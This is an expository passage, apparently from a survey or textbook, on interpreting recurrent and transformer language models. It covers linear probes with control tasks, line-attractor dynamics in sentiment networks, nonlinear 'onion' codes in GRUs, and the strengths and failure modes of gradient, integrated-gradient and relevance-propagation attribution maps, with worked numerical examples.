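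## Decoding and tracing the whole hidden state

A unit that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose is hard to label, but its value may make sense alongside the values of other units. The tools described so far examine units one at a time or, like RNNVis, sort them into groups. A probe instead predicts a property from all the units together, using a weight for each one. Dynamical analysis traces how the whole state changes from one word to the next.

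### A clear signal in two unreadable units

Suppose that a distributed code, like the earlier one for quotations and brackets, mixes two other properties. One is q, which is +1 in speech and −1 in narration. The other is p, the position in the line, which falls from +1 at the start to −1 at the end. The network stores both in the same two units:

u1 = 0.3q + 0.6p

u2 = 0.3q − 0.6p

| Point in the text | u1 | u2 | u1 + u2 |
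|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, start of line | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Speech, middle of line | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Speech, end of line | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Narration, start of line | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Narration, middle of line | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Narration, end of line | −0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

A map of u1 would show every line fading from blue towards red, with speech a little bluer than narration at the same point. u1 is 0.3 both in the middle of a line of speech and at the start of a line of narration. If speech and narration are equally common, the best threshold on either unit sorts only 75% of characters correctly, while the sum of the two units sorts them all. On a chart with axes u1 and u2, this sum measures how far the state lies along the diagonal.

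Someone might notice the pattern by comparing the maps of two units, but with 650 units the sum could involve hundreds of different weights, which nobody could work out by eye.

### Training a probe and checking it

A linear probe learns the weights from labelled text, one per unit, like the classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to their network. The researcher then tests it on text held back from training. In the example above, the probe would give u1 and u2 equal weights. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) dates what may be the first such studies to 2015, the year of both heat maps, and mentions one from 2016 that decoded grammar from a recurrent translation network.

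A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline, such as the score for always giving the most common answer. Even a score well above the baseline can mislead, because the probe itself may have learned the task. For example, a hidden state usually reveals which word the network has just read, so a probe trained to label parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb and "table" a noun without using any grammatical information in the network.

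Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes it, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label throughout the corpus, so "walk" might always be labelled a preposition. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on the random ones may have done little more than memorise words, so one that scores 95% and 70% is much better evidence about the network. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with extra layers, at similar accuracy.

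A control has to match the shortcut available to the probe. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One set of control probes was therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than these controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

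*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes a little too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property. Random labels expose memorisation, but a highly selective probe for nesting depth could still be relying on indentation. The map of the Linux cell has the same ambiguity.

### Two strategies for nested arithmetic

A probe can also compare rival accounts of how a network works. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'*, trained GRUs with only 15 units to read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) and give the result. They considered two strategies. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and keeps the unfinished results on a stack. The cumulative strategy keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives, so it only has to remember the signs in front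 of the open brackets. The strategies require different numbers in memory:

| Number just read | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |

Both give −1 once all the brackets have closed. Hupkes and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict the recursive values from the hidden state of their best GRU and another to predict the cumulative values. They tested the probes on 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, two more than in the longest training examples. The cumulative probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, compared with only 0.52 for the recursive probe. Both probes were linear and used the same hidden states, so the gap probably comes from the network rather than the probes.

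The fit was imperfect. The true running total changes only when the network reads a number, but the decoded total drifted at every symbol. Under the cumulative strategy, expressions with all their closing brackets at the end, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), should be easy, because nothing after a closing bracket depends on the stored signs. But the GRU did much worse on these expressions than on those that nest to the left, and the cumulative probe also did badly on them. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy.

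The output weights also show that one of the two units whose values changed sharply with the sign has little direct effect on the answer.

### Using a probe to correct a network

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied subject–verb agreement in a network with the same design as the English one in which Lakretz and colleagues later found the number units. They trained separate probes on the hidden state, the cell state and each gate in each layer to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural.

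Probing worked best on the second layer's cell state. Averaged over the words of the test sentences, that probe was right 91% of the time when the network later chose the correct verb and 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one. In the sentences where the network chose wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared.

Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate probe on the cell state at each word position and tested it at all the others. Probes trained in the middle of the sentence worked well at one another's positions, but the probe trained at the subject transferred poorly. Number therefore seems to have one code around the subject and a more stable one afterwards. The short-range number units may explain this. At the subject they encode the same number as the long-range units, so a probe may use them, but they change value at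 the next noun.

In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb, the probes' accuracy fell below chance after a misleading noun. This suggests that the probes were still picking up some signal, since a probe with only two possible answers would otherwise score near chance. Giulianelli and colleagues instead conclude that the state no longer contained any information about number. The signal may be the number of the misleading noun, which would also help reconcile this result with the finding by Lakretz and colleagues that the long-range units were almost always right even when the network's verb was wrong. A probe reads both kinds of unit, so the short-range ones can cause errors in its output, just as they may in the network's.

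To test whether the network used the information the probes had found, Giulianelli and colleagues stopped it just after the subject and compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer. They calculated the gradient of the probe's error with respect to each unit, moved the hidden and cell states slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and ran the network on the rest of the sentence. In the two-unit example, this correction would raise or lower u1 and u2 by equal amounts, which would change their sum without changing their difference, and therefore without changing the position in the line.

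The correction raised the share of correct verbs from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. It hardly affected how well the network predicted other words. Its effect on the decoded grammatical number lasted to the end of the sentence and also appeared in the gates, which the researchers had not modified.

This is evidence that the probes found something the network uses, but the numbers are small. The test set had 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, so the percentages correspond to a rise from 32 to 35 natural sentences and from 261 to 279 nonsense ones. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. The correction also needs the right answer in advance, so it can test the probe but can't improve a network in use.

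### Decodable but unused

Without a test of this kind, even a perfect probe cannot show that the network uses the property being decoded. In the two-unit example, suppose the rest of the network depends only on u1 − u2. A probe could distinguish speech from narration perfectly using u1 + u2, but switching from speech to narration would not change u1 − u2 or any prediction based on it.

*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a less extreme case, an LSTM trained to restore missing suffixes in Basque, which marks grammatical roles with word endings. Probes could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix even when the network had chosen a wrong one. Either the network failed to use information it had, or the probes, which had two hidden layers, computed part of the answer themselves.

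### Fixed points and linear approximations

A probe also shows little about how information enters the state or stays there. Dynamical analysis starts with the fixed points, the states h* that the network's update F leaves unchanged when the input is neutral, so that F(h*, 0) = h*. A network at a fixed point would stay there through any number of neutral words.

To find out what happens nearby, the researcher replaces the complicated update with a linear approximation. If the state is a small distance d from h*, then after the next word x that distance is roughly:

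new d = J × d + K × x

J and K are tables of gradients. J contains the gradient of each unit's next value with respect to each unit's current value, and K contains the gradients with respect to the input. In certain directions, J multiplies any displacement by a fixed factor λ at each step. The displacement then fades like the value in a cell whose forget gate stays at λ, so at λ = 0.999 it takes about a thousand words to shrink to 37% of its size. But this memory is stored along a direction through the whole state rather than in one cell.

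A line attractor is a line of fixed points that pulls the state back from either side but lets it rest anywhere along the line. Two units are enough to make one:

new u1 = 0.75u1 + 0.25u2

new u2 = 0.25u1 + 0.75u2

Each step preserves the sum of the two units and halves their difference. Suppose both start at 0 and the word "delicious" pushes them to 0.3 and 0.1. Over the next three neutral words, they move to 0.25 and 0.15, then 0.225 and 0.175, then about 0.21 and 0.19. A heat map of either unit would show its value changing, but the sum stays at 0.4. A later word such as "stale" could push the sum back towards zero.

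### Sentiment as a position on a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) looked for this structure in networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used three datasets and trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and one other gated design. They describe the traces of individual units as inscrutable at a glance.

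The state as a whole was much simpler. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state across 1,000 reviews, far fewer than before training. The state began near the middle of this small space. Words such as "amazing" pushed it towards one end, words such as "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words had little effect.

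Maheswaranathan and colleagues then searched for fixed points by starting from states the network had visited and adjusting them until a neutral input barely changed them. They found about 500, spread along a curve close to a straight line. Near these points, changes to the state faded most slowly along the line, over roughly a thousand words. In the next two slowest directions, they faded over about a hundred. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end, the effect of its first word would retain about 84% of its strength along the line and about 17% in the next two directions.

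The network uses its position along the line of fixed points. Its output is a weighted sum of its final state, and the line runs in much the same direction as those weights, so moving the state along the line changes the output. The running score in these networks is a direction through many units, whereas the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found carried most of the score in a single coordinate.

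The line explains most of the classification but not all of the computation. From one word to the next, the linear approximation predicted the LSTM's state with an error of about 10%. These errors built up over a whole review, so a network run entirely on the approximation classified reviews much worse than the LSTM. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task itself needs little more than a linear update.

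Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the networks mostly count positive and negative words. A model that does only this, ignoring word order, is a natural comparison. These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset | Word counts only | Plain network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.37 | 92.96 | 95.84 | 95.05 |
| IMDB | 88.53 | 87.08 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.74 | 78.09 | 80.25 | 80.09 |

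According to the paper, the gated networks are a few percentage points more accurate than word counts, perhaps because of phrases such as "not bad". That is roughly true for Yelp, but the advantage almost disappears on the treebank, and word counts did best on IMDB. Little of the networks' accuracy therefore requires a mechanism beyond counting, although two models with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes.

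*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied how networks handle "not". In a toy task, "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" negated the next four. A GRU trained on this task still had a line attractor, but it also had faster-decaying directions for the effects of the two modifiers. Because these directions fade after a few words, the negation can end without erasing the running score.

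According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), earlier work found that networks with N classes accumulate evidence on a simplex with N − 1 dimensions. The simplex is a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

### Cells tested in isolation

In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) studied the dynamics of each LSTM cell separately. They took each cell out of a trained network, kept its learned weights, and gave it two standard test signals, a sudden step and a smooth wave. They then measured how strongly the cell responded and how quickly it settled at a new value.

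Their networks processed handwritten digits, share prices, carbon dioxide levels and proteins, not ordinary text. To check the measurements, they ablated cells in the full networks. Removing cells with strong responses generally did more damage in the networks for digits and carbon dioxide, but in the protein network the choice of cell made little difference.

The method is quick and needs no labels, but it can miss memory that depends on connections between cells. In the two-unit line attractor, u1 alone keeps only 75% of its value at each step, so it would appear to lose that value within a few words, although u1 and u2 together can hold a score indefinitely.

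### Line length as a curve

The activation of one cell that Karpathy and colleagues mapped declined steadily over each line of *War and Peace*. A decade later, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026; first released in October 2025) examined how a large transformer, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracks line length in prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model has to work out the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line and determine whether the next word will fit.

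A linear probe predicted the character count almost perfectly, explaining 98.5% of its variation, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the count along a curve rather than a single direction. When they averaged the model's internal vectors separately for each count from 1 to 150, the averages twisted through a six-dimensional space that held 95% of the variation. A weighted sum can still track the count, as height tracks the number of steps climbed on a spiral staircase, but it doesn't capture the rest of the curve's shape.

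A curve that bends through six dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart, whereas a single direction would have to place 150 counts close together or use very large values. The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. If a model stored both as plain numbers and compared them by multiplying, a count of 45 would give 2,250 in a line of 50 characters and 4,500 in a line of 100, although only the first line is nearly full.

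Now suppose each character instead takes up 2 degrees on a circle, and the model turns the angle for the character count forward by 10 degrees before comparing it with the angle for the line length. The match, measured by the cosine of the difference between the angles, is perfect (1) for a count of 45 in a line of 50, and poor (−0.17) for the same count in a line of 100. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare positions, doing something similar on the more complicated curve. Together, several heads with different offsets gave a precise estimate of the space left in the line.

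Two interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional space greatly increased the model's error when a line break came next but had little effect elsewhere. In a test sentence, replacing the average vector for the true count with the average vector for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

Architecture is only one possible reason for the contrast with the 2015 cell. The LSTM read one character at a time and could carry its estimate forward in a cell, while a transformer reads tokens of different lengths and uses attention to add up those lengths from earlier positions. The tasks also differed, because *War and Peace* had lines of roughly constant length, so a falling value and one threshold could be enough, while Claude had to compare two changing quantities. The map of the 2015 cell also does not rule out a similar curve elsewhere in that network,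 because nobody examined the other cells for one.

Gurnee and colleagues started with one-dimensional probes and made little progress. A probe can only test for the quantity given by its labels, and the researchers needed features extracted without labels to learn which quantities to probe for, such as the width of the previous line as distinct from the count in the current one.

### Codes that a weighted sum cannot read

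No linear probe can decode some kinds of memory. For example, a single number can store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 0.372. Reading them back requires identifying the largest part, 0.3, subtracting it, and looking at what remains. No fixed multiple of the number gives the second digit, because 0.372 and 0.972 have the same second digit, while 0.382, which is much closer to 0.372, has a different one.

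Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a similar code in small GRUs. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Networks of every size from 48 to 1,024 units solved the task almost perfectly. To locate the symbols, Csordás and colleagues searched for a separate set of directions for each position, then tried to change one or more symbols by replacing the values in those directions. They also tried directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and a third method that assumed a code by size, like the digits above. The table shows how often each change produced the intended sequence, in per cent:

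| Units | Directions for single symbols | Directions for pairs | Code by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The smallest networks stored each symbol in the same direction at every position and used its magnitude to encode the position. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off one symbol to reach the next. Linear probes and probes with extra layers failed to decode them, but a probe that removed symbols one by one succeeded almost every time. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that information is missing, and the low score for the recursive strategy in nested arithmetic should be read with the same caution.

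Csordás and colleagues found the clue to the onion code in a heat map of gate values at each step. In the 1,024-unit network, the gates closed sharply at different positions, which froze different units in turn. In the 64-unit network, they all closed gradually together, so each new symbol entered at a smaller scale. The map did not prove that the code existed, but it led them to the right hypothesis after two linear ones had failed. The code may matter less for large language models, because it suits only sequences that a network reads back in a fixed order, and larger GRUs could use separate directions.

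Research on newer recurrent models has run into similar problems. Mamba, a state-space model, carries a fixed-size state through the text. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a word's influence on this state decays exponentially with distance, much as the value in an LSTM cell decays when it isn't refreshed. The paper notes that this explains when Mamba forgets but not what it forgets, so it uses auto-encoders trained on the hidden states to identify the lost information.

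A change of coordinates can also make the state readable. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied small models that had to store pairs of symbols and return one member of a pair when given the other. A heat map of the raw state had no clear pattern. When the researchers projected the state into a table with a row and a column for each symbol in the vocabulary, the table closely matched the pairs the model had read.

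*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) translated the recurrent states of Mamba language models into words that stood for intermediate concepts. On every group of tests in Mamba-2, reading from the recurrent state worked better than reading from the vectors passed between layers. Whether editing those concepts changed the model's answers depended on the task, how the researchers constructed the edit and where they applied it.

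## Measuring sensitivity to each word by gradients

Sensitivity maps are meant to show which words a particular answer depends on. Probes and dynamical analysis don't show this, though they can reveal what a network's memory holds.

### From a score to a coloured word

The researcher runs a backward pass from an output score S, such as the score for "negative", to each word's embedding e, the vector that represents the word in the network, without changing the weights. This gives a gradient dS/de for each dimension of each word's embedding, and its absolute value |dS/de| is the sensitivity.

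Li and colleagues plotted these values directly, with one row per word and one column per dimension. Colouring the text itself takes one number per word. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, added up the squared gradients of each word. Other options are to add up the absolute values or to take the norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The choice can change which word looks most important, as in this example with two dimensions:

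| Word | Gradient in dimension 1 | Gradient in dimension 2 | Sum of absolute values | Norm | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hate | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| movie | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0 |

"Movie" is brighter if the researcher adds the absolute values of the gradients, and "hate" is brighter if the researcher takes their norm. A plain sum gives "movie" a value of zero because its two gradients cancel, even though a change in either dimension would change the score.

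In *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP*, Tixier (2017) interprets such a map as showing which words need to change least to change the score most. Here, a change means a tiny shift in a word's embedding. Replacing "hate" with even a close synonym shifts the embedding further, so the gradient may not predict how an edit to the sentence would affect the score.

Sensitivity maps of recurrent networks are older than the paper by Li and colleagues. *Multi-Dimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* (2007) plotted the absolute gradients of one output with respect to each pixel of a handwritten digit, and found that the network responded to context from across the whole image. *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) uses the term "sequential Jacobian" for the gradients of every output at every step with respect to every input at every step. One of its plots comes from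 a bidirectional network, which combines a recurrent network that reads forwards with one that reads backwards. The network read handwriting as a series of pen positions, and its output at step 300 was sensitive to about 100 steps on either side.

Graves also warned that "sensitivity does not correspond directly to contextual importance". An input that never varies, such as the silence at the start of every recording, carries no information, but a network can be very sensitive to it because training never exposed the network to a change there. Similarly, a full stop that ends every review could get a strong colour. In the handwriting example, the gradients were larger for the pen's horizontal position than for its vertical one. Graves attributed this to the smaller variance of the horizontal values, not to the network using them more.

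### "I hate the movie" in three networks

Li and colleagues trained three networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, all with 60 dimensions for both the embeddings and the hidden layer. Their accuracies on whole sentences, in per cent, were:

| Network | Five grades | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 42.9 | 85.0 |
| LSTM | 46.9 | 87.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8 | 87.8 |

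Arras and colleagues later tested the bidirectional network the team released and measured only 46.3% and 82.9%, but they don't comment on the gap.

All three maps of "I hate the movie" highlighted "hate", but the LSTM's map focused on it more clearly than the plain network's, and the bidirectional map highlighted almost nothing else. All three networks correctly classified the second sentence, "I hate the movie that I saw last night". "Hate" still stood out after seven or eight more steps, though the plain network's map also highlighted many words unrelated to sentiment.

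Li and colleagues attribute the sharper maps to the gates, which can filter out irrelevant words, and say this focus explains the LSTM's success. The first claim is plausible, but the second is based on a few sentences built around the same verb, and the LSTM's advantage on the two-way task was only two points. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the network is more accurate on sentences with sharper maps.

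### Class score or loss

There is some doubt about what these maps show. The formula in the paper takes the gradient of the class score, while the text that introduces the figures describes them as gradients of the loss. The difference is easy to work out from a result in Graves's book. With respect to the score that a class has before the softmax, the gradient of the loss is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. If there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of p, then for each number in an embedding:

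gradient of loss = −(1 − p) × (gradient of correct score − gradient of wrong score)

The factor 1 − p is the same for every word, so it changes the overall strength of a sentence's map but not the pattern within it. All else being equal, a network that assigns 99% probability to the right answer has a map ten times fainter than one that assigns 90%. Differences in raw colour strength between two networks therefore partly reflect differences in their confidence. The finding that "hate" stands out more from its neighbours in the LSTM is more reliable, because it concerns relative strength within one map.

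The two kinds of map can also disagree about single words. With two classes, a word that raises both scores equally has a strong colour on a map of the correct class's score but none on a map of the loss. With five grades, the loss map mixes in the gradients of all the wrong grades, each weighted by its probability. Tixier recommends starting the backward pass from the prediction rather than the loss. This is better for a map meant to explain the network's answer, because the loss also depends on the label a human annotator gave the sentence.

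### Maps of copying, and a measure without gradients

In the same paper, Li and colleagues also map an autoencoder, a network that reads a sentence into a vector and then must reproduce the sentence word by word. They trained it on 4 million English sentences. For each word it produced, they averaged the sensitivities over the 1,000 dimensions of every earlier word. These maps are easier to judge than those for sentiment because the correct source of each output word is known. When the network was about to produce "hate", its output was most sensitive to the part of the input around "hate", and they report the same for "movie", "plot" and "boring".

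The input had less influence as the network produced more words. By the time it reached "boring", the output was more sensitive to "plot" and "is", which it had just produced, than to "boring" in the original sentence. The paper interprets this as the network relying more and more on its own recent output to guess the next word. That may be right, but the original "boring" is also many steps away, and gradients can shrink over distance for other reasons.

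Their second way of measuring a word's importance is to average all the embeddings in a sentence and score each word by its squared distance from that average in each dimension. This requires no gradients. They reasoned that training moves the embeddings of important words away from the rest. The measure highlighted the sentiment words well, but it works only for embeddings that the network learned for its task. It also ignores everything the network does after looking up the embeddings, and it ignores word order, so each word would get the same score in "not bad, just good" as in "not good, just bad".

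*Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (Aubakirova and Bansal, 2016) soon applied the gradient method to a convolutional network, which has no recurrence, that judged whether requests on Wikipedia were polite. In the heat map of one request, "help" was coloured much more strongly than "please" or "could you". In another, "somebody" had some weight. This matched an earlier hint, from inspecting single units, that indefinite pronouns mark less polite requests.

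They then tested the hint on an independent, older classifier with hand-designed features. They added features for indefinite pronouns and for punctuation such as "???", and dropped the old pronoun features, which had weaker activations and sensitivities. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.8%, and each change contributed about half of the gain. The improvement is small, and the maps were only part of the evidence behind it.

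### The clause that the map missed

The third movie sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". On the plain network's map, only the second clause had much colour. A reader of the map would expect a positive label, but the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. Li and colleagues then gave the network only "though the plot is interesting", which it confidently classified as positive. The first clause must therefore have changed the classification, although it had little colour on the map.

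The LSTM's map emphasised the first clause, and the bidirectional map highlighted both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". Li and colleagues present the plain network's map as a limitation of their method, and suggest that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation when the network is highly nonlinear. The failure was noticeable because the map conflicted with the network's answer. If the network had wrongly answered "positive", the same map would have looked like a convincing explanation of the mistake.

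### Saturation

A strong influence can have a tiny gradient. Suppose that a measures how harshly the first clause condemns the film, b measures some lesser complaint, and the score for "negative" is:

S = tanh(3a) + 0.2b

At a = b = 1, the gradient for a is 3 × (1 − tanh²(3)), or about 0.03, because tanh is nearly flat at 3. The gradient for b is 0.2, so a sensitivity map would colour b nearly seven times as strongly as a. But setting a to zero lowers S by 0.995, while setting b to zero lowers it by only 0.2.

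The gradients are correct. If the first clause became 10% milder, S would fall by 0.004, and the same cut in b would lower S by 0.02. A gradient gives the effect of such small changes, but people who look at a map usually want to know what the answer depends on. The two differ when a unit is saturated, meaning its input has pushed it onto the flat part of its curve.

An LSTM has many places where this can happen, since every gate is a sigmoid and the cell passes through a tanh on its way to the hidden state. Suppose a cell's value c starts at 0 and each harsh word in a review adds 1 to it. The slope of tanh(c) is 0.42 after one such word and 0.01 after three. Each of the three words is therefore coloured about 40 times more faintly than the single word was, so repeating a complaint makes each instance of it look less important.

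### Fading through time

"Hate" is also seven words further from the output than "interesting", and this affects its gradient too. Number the nine words of the sentence, so that "hate" is word 2. The last update of an LSTM cell is c₉ = f₉ × c₈ + i₉ × g₉. If the gates stay fixed, a small change in c₈ changes c₉ by f₉ times as much. In the same way, c₈ depends on c₇ at the rate f₈, and so on back to "hate". Multiplying the rates gives:

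dc₉/dc₂ = f₃ × f₄ × f₅ × f₆ × f₇ × f₈ × f₉

The gradient also has to get from the score to the last cell state, and from the earlier cell state to the word's embedding. Along this path, for one cell:

dS/de₂ = [dS/dh₉ × o₉ × (1 − tanh²(c₉))] × (f₃ × … × f₉) × [i₂ × dg₂/de₂]

The first bracket describes how the network reads the cell at the end. It is zero if the output gate o₉ is shut, whatever the cell holds, and small if c₉ is saturated. The last bracket describes how strongly "hate" wrote to the cell. The middle term is the product of the seven forget gates. If they are all 0.9, about 48% of the gradient survives, compared with about 8% at 0.7 and less than 1% at 0.5. "Interesting" is the last word, so no forget gate reduces its gradient.

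These are the same factors that shrink a value stored in the cell. If "hate" is faint for this reason, little of what it wrote is left in the cell, and the map is right to show it as faint. (The full gradient also includes paths through the gates and the hidden state, which can carry the influence of a word after the direct path has faded.)

In a plain recurrent network, the gradient for a word can vanish even though the final state still depends on that word. One example is a single unit with the update h = tanh(3 × h_prev + x), where x is 0 for neutral words. Once "hate" has pushed this unit to −0.995, it stays there, because tanh(3 × −0.995) is again −0.995. After "love" it would stay at +0.995, so the final state shows which of the two words the unit read. But the gradient shrinks by a factor of 3 × (1 − 0.995²), or 0.03, at each step, and after seven words less than one ten-billionth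 of it is left. The gradient is this small because a tiny change in "hate" has almost no effect on the final state, even though replacing the word with "love" would reverse its sign.

Such a latch would explain why the plain network output "very negative" while its map showed little sensitivity to the first clause. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't look for one. An LSTM can do something similar by using its hidden state to refresh a cell at every step.

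Early words can also have large gradients. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, computed the gradients of the final hidden state with respect to each of 100 inputs, in networks with 200 units. In untrained plain networks, a few recent inputs dominated. After training on the task of adding two marked numbers from a long sequence, the gradients were stable over roughly the last ten inputs and rose sharply for earlier ones. A map of that network would have coloured the early inputs strongly, although the network had failed to learn the task.

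Dobson and Ragni also studied networks whose recurrent weights preserve the length of vectors. The gradients stayed a reasonable size at every distance, but the gradients for different inputs pointed in increasingly similar directions. If two words push the state in the same direction, the network can't later distinguish them. A heat map with one number per word can't show this, because the gradients for both words are a reasonable size. Dobson and Ragni did not study gated networks such as the LSTM, and they leave the effect of gates to future work.

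### Gradient times input

The simplest variant multiplies each gradient by its input value and adds up the products for each word. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) justifies this by noting that raw gradients do not account for the importance of the feature itself. For example, if S = 0.2b + 0.1d, with b = 1 and d = 5, the gradient is larger for b (0.2) than for d (0.1), but d contributes more to S. The products equal the two contributions, 0.2 for b and 0.5 for d.

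Li and colleagues justify their method by approximating the score as w × e plus a constant, where w is the gradient and e is the word's embedding. In that approximation, a word contributes w × e to the score, but their sensitivity measure keeps only the size of w. The product w × e also has a sign, so a map of it can separate words that raise the score from words that lower it.

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help with saturation, because the product is still a prediction from the slope at one point. In the tanh example both inputs are 1, so the results are again 0.03 and 0.2.

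### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) deals with saturation by collecting gradients at many points. The researcher picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of input, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input x. For each dimension, integrated gradients multiply the total distance moved by the average gradient along the way:

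attribution = (x − x′) × average of dS/dx between x′ and x

In the tanh example, the baseline is a = b = 0. Sampled at five points, the gradient for a is:

| Share of the way from baseline to input | Gradient for a |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.75 |
| 30% | 1.46 |
| 50% | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.05 |

The average is 0.995, the full effect of removing a. The gradient for b is 0.2 everywhere, so b gets 0.2. The two attributions sum to 1.195, the difference between S at the input and S at the baseline. Integrated gradients always sum to this difference, a property called completeness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also lists implementation invariance as a property of the method, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

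The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline for a were 0.9 instead of 0, a would get only 0.004, and b would again look far more important. Zero is a natural baseline for images, where it represents a black pixel, but an all-zero embedding doesn't represent a word, and neither does an embedding at 30% of its normal length. The method therefore averages over inputs that never occurred in training. A sentiment network may also favour one answer when every embedding is zero, and the attributions then explain only the difference from that baseline output.

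Integrated gradients require one backward pass per point, while plain gradients require only one in total. People who apply gradient methods to today's large language models often consider the extra computation worthwhile. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes plain gradient maps as often noisy, and *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the methods it compared. SmoothGrad also reduces noise, by averaging the gradients over several randomly perturbed copies of the input.

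### Relevance propagation through gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the words, rather than using gradients in the usual sense. When a unit is a weighted sum of others, each receives relevance in proportion to its term in the sum. In the tanh example, the score of 1.195 splits into 0.995 for the tanh and 0.2 for b, and the tanh passes its whole share to a. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that this amounts to replacing the slope of tanh at the current point with its average slope from zero, so a keeps its relevance here even though tanh is saturated.

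An LSTM also multiplies units together, and a proportional rule doesn't specify how to divide relevance between the factors of a product. Arras and colleagues proposed assigning all of it to the value being scaled and none to the gate. They argue that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined how large the product was.

Suppose a cell has relevance 0.8 and value 1.2, the sum of f × c_prev = 0.9 and i × g = 0.3. Three quarters of the relevance, 0.6, goes back to the previous cell state, and the remaining 0.2 goes to g. From g, this share continues to the current word and the previous hidden state. A small constant in the rule keeps the division from producing very large values when positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

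Relevance fades differently from a gradient. If f = 0.9 and nothing new is added to the cell, each step back multiplies the gradient by 0.9, but all the relevance goes to the previous state because nothing else contributed to the cell. An early word loses relevance only when later words add to the same cell.

Arras and colleagues compared relevance propagation with squared gradients on the released bidirectional network. For the grade "very negative", the gradient maps sometimes strongly coloured words of praise, such as "thrilling" in "neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be". Relevance propagation gave "thrilling" a negative value, meaning that the word counted against the grade. It also gave "not" negative relevance before "horrible" and positive relevance before "good", so its maps reflected the effect of negation in context.

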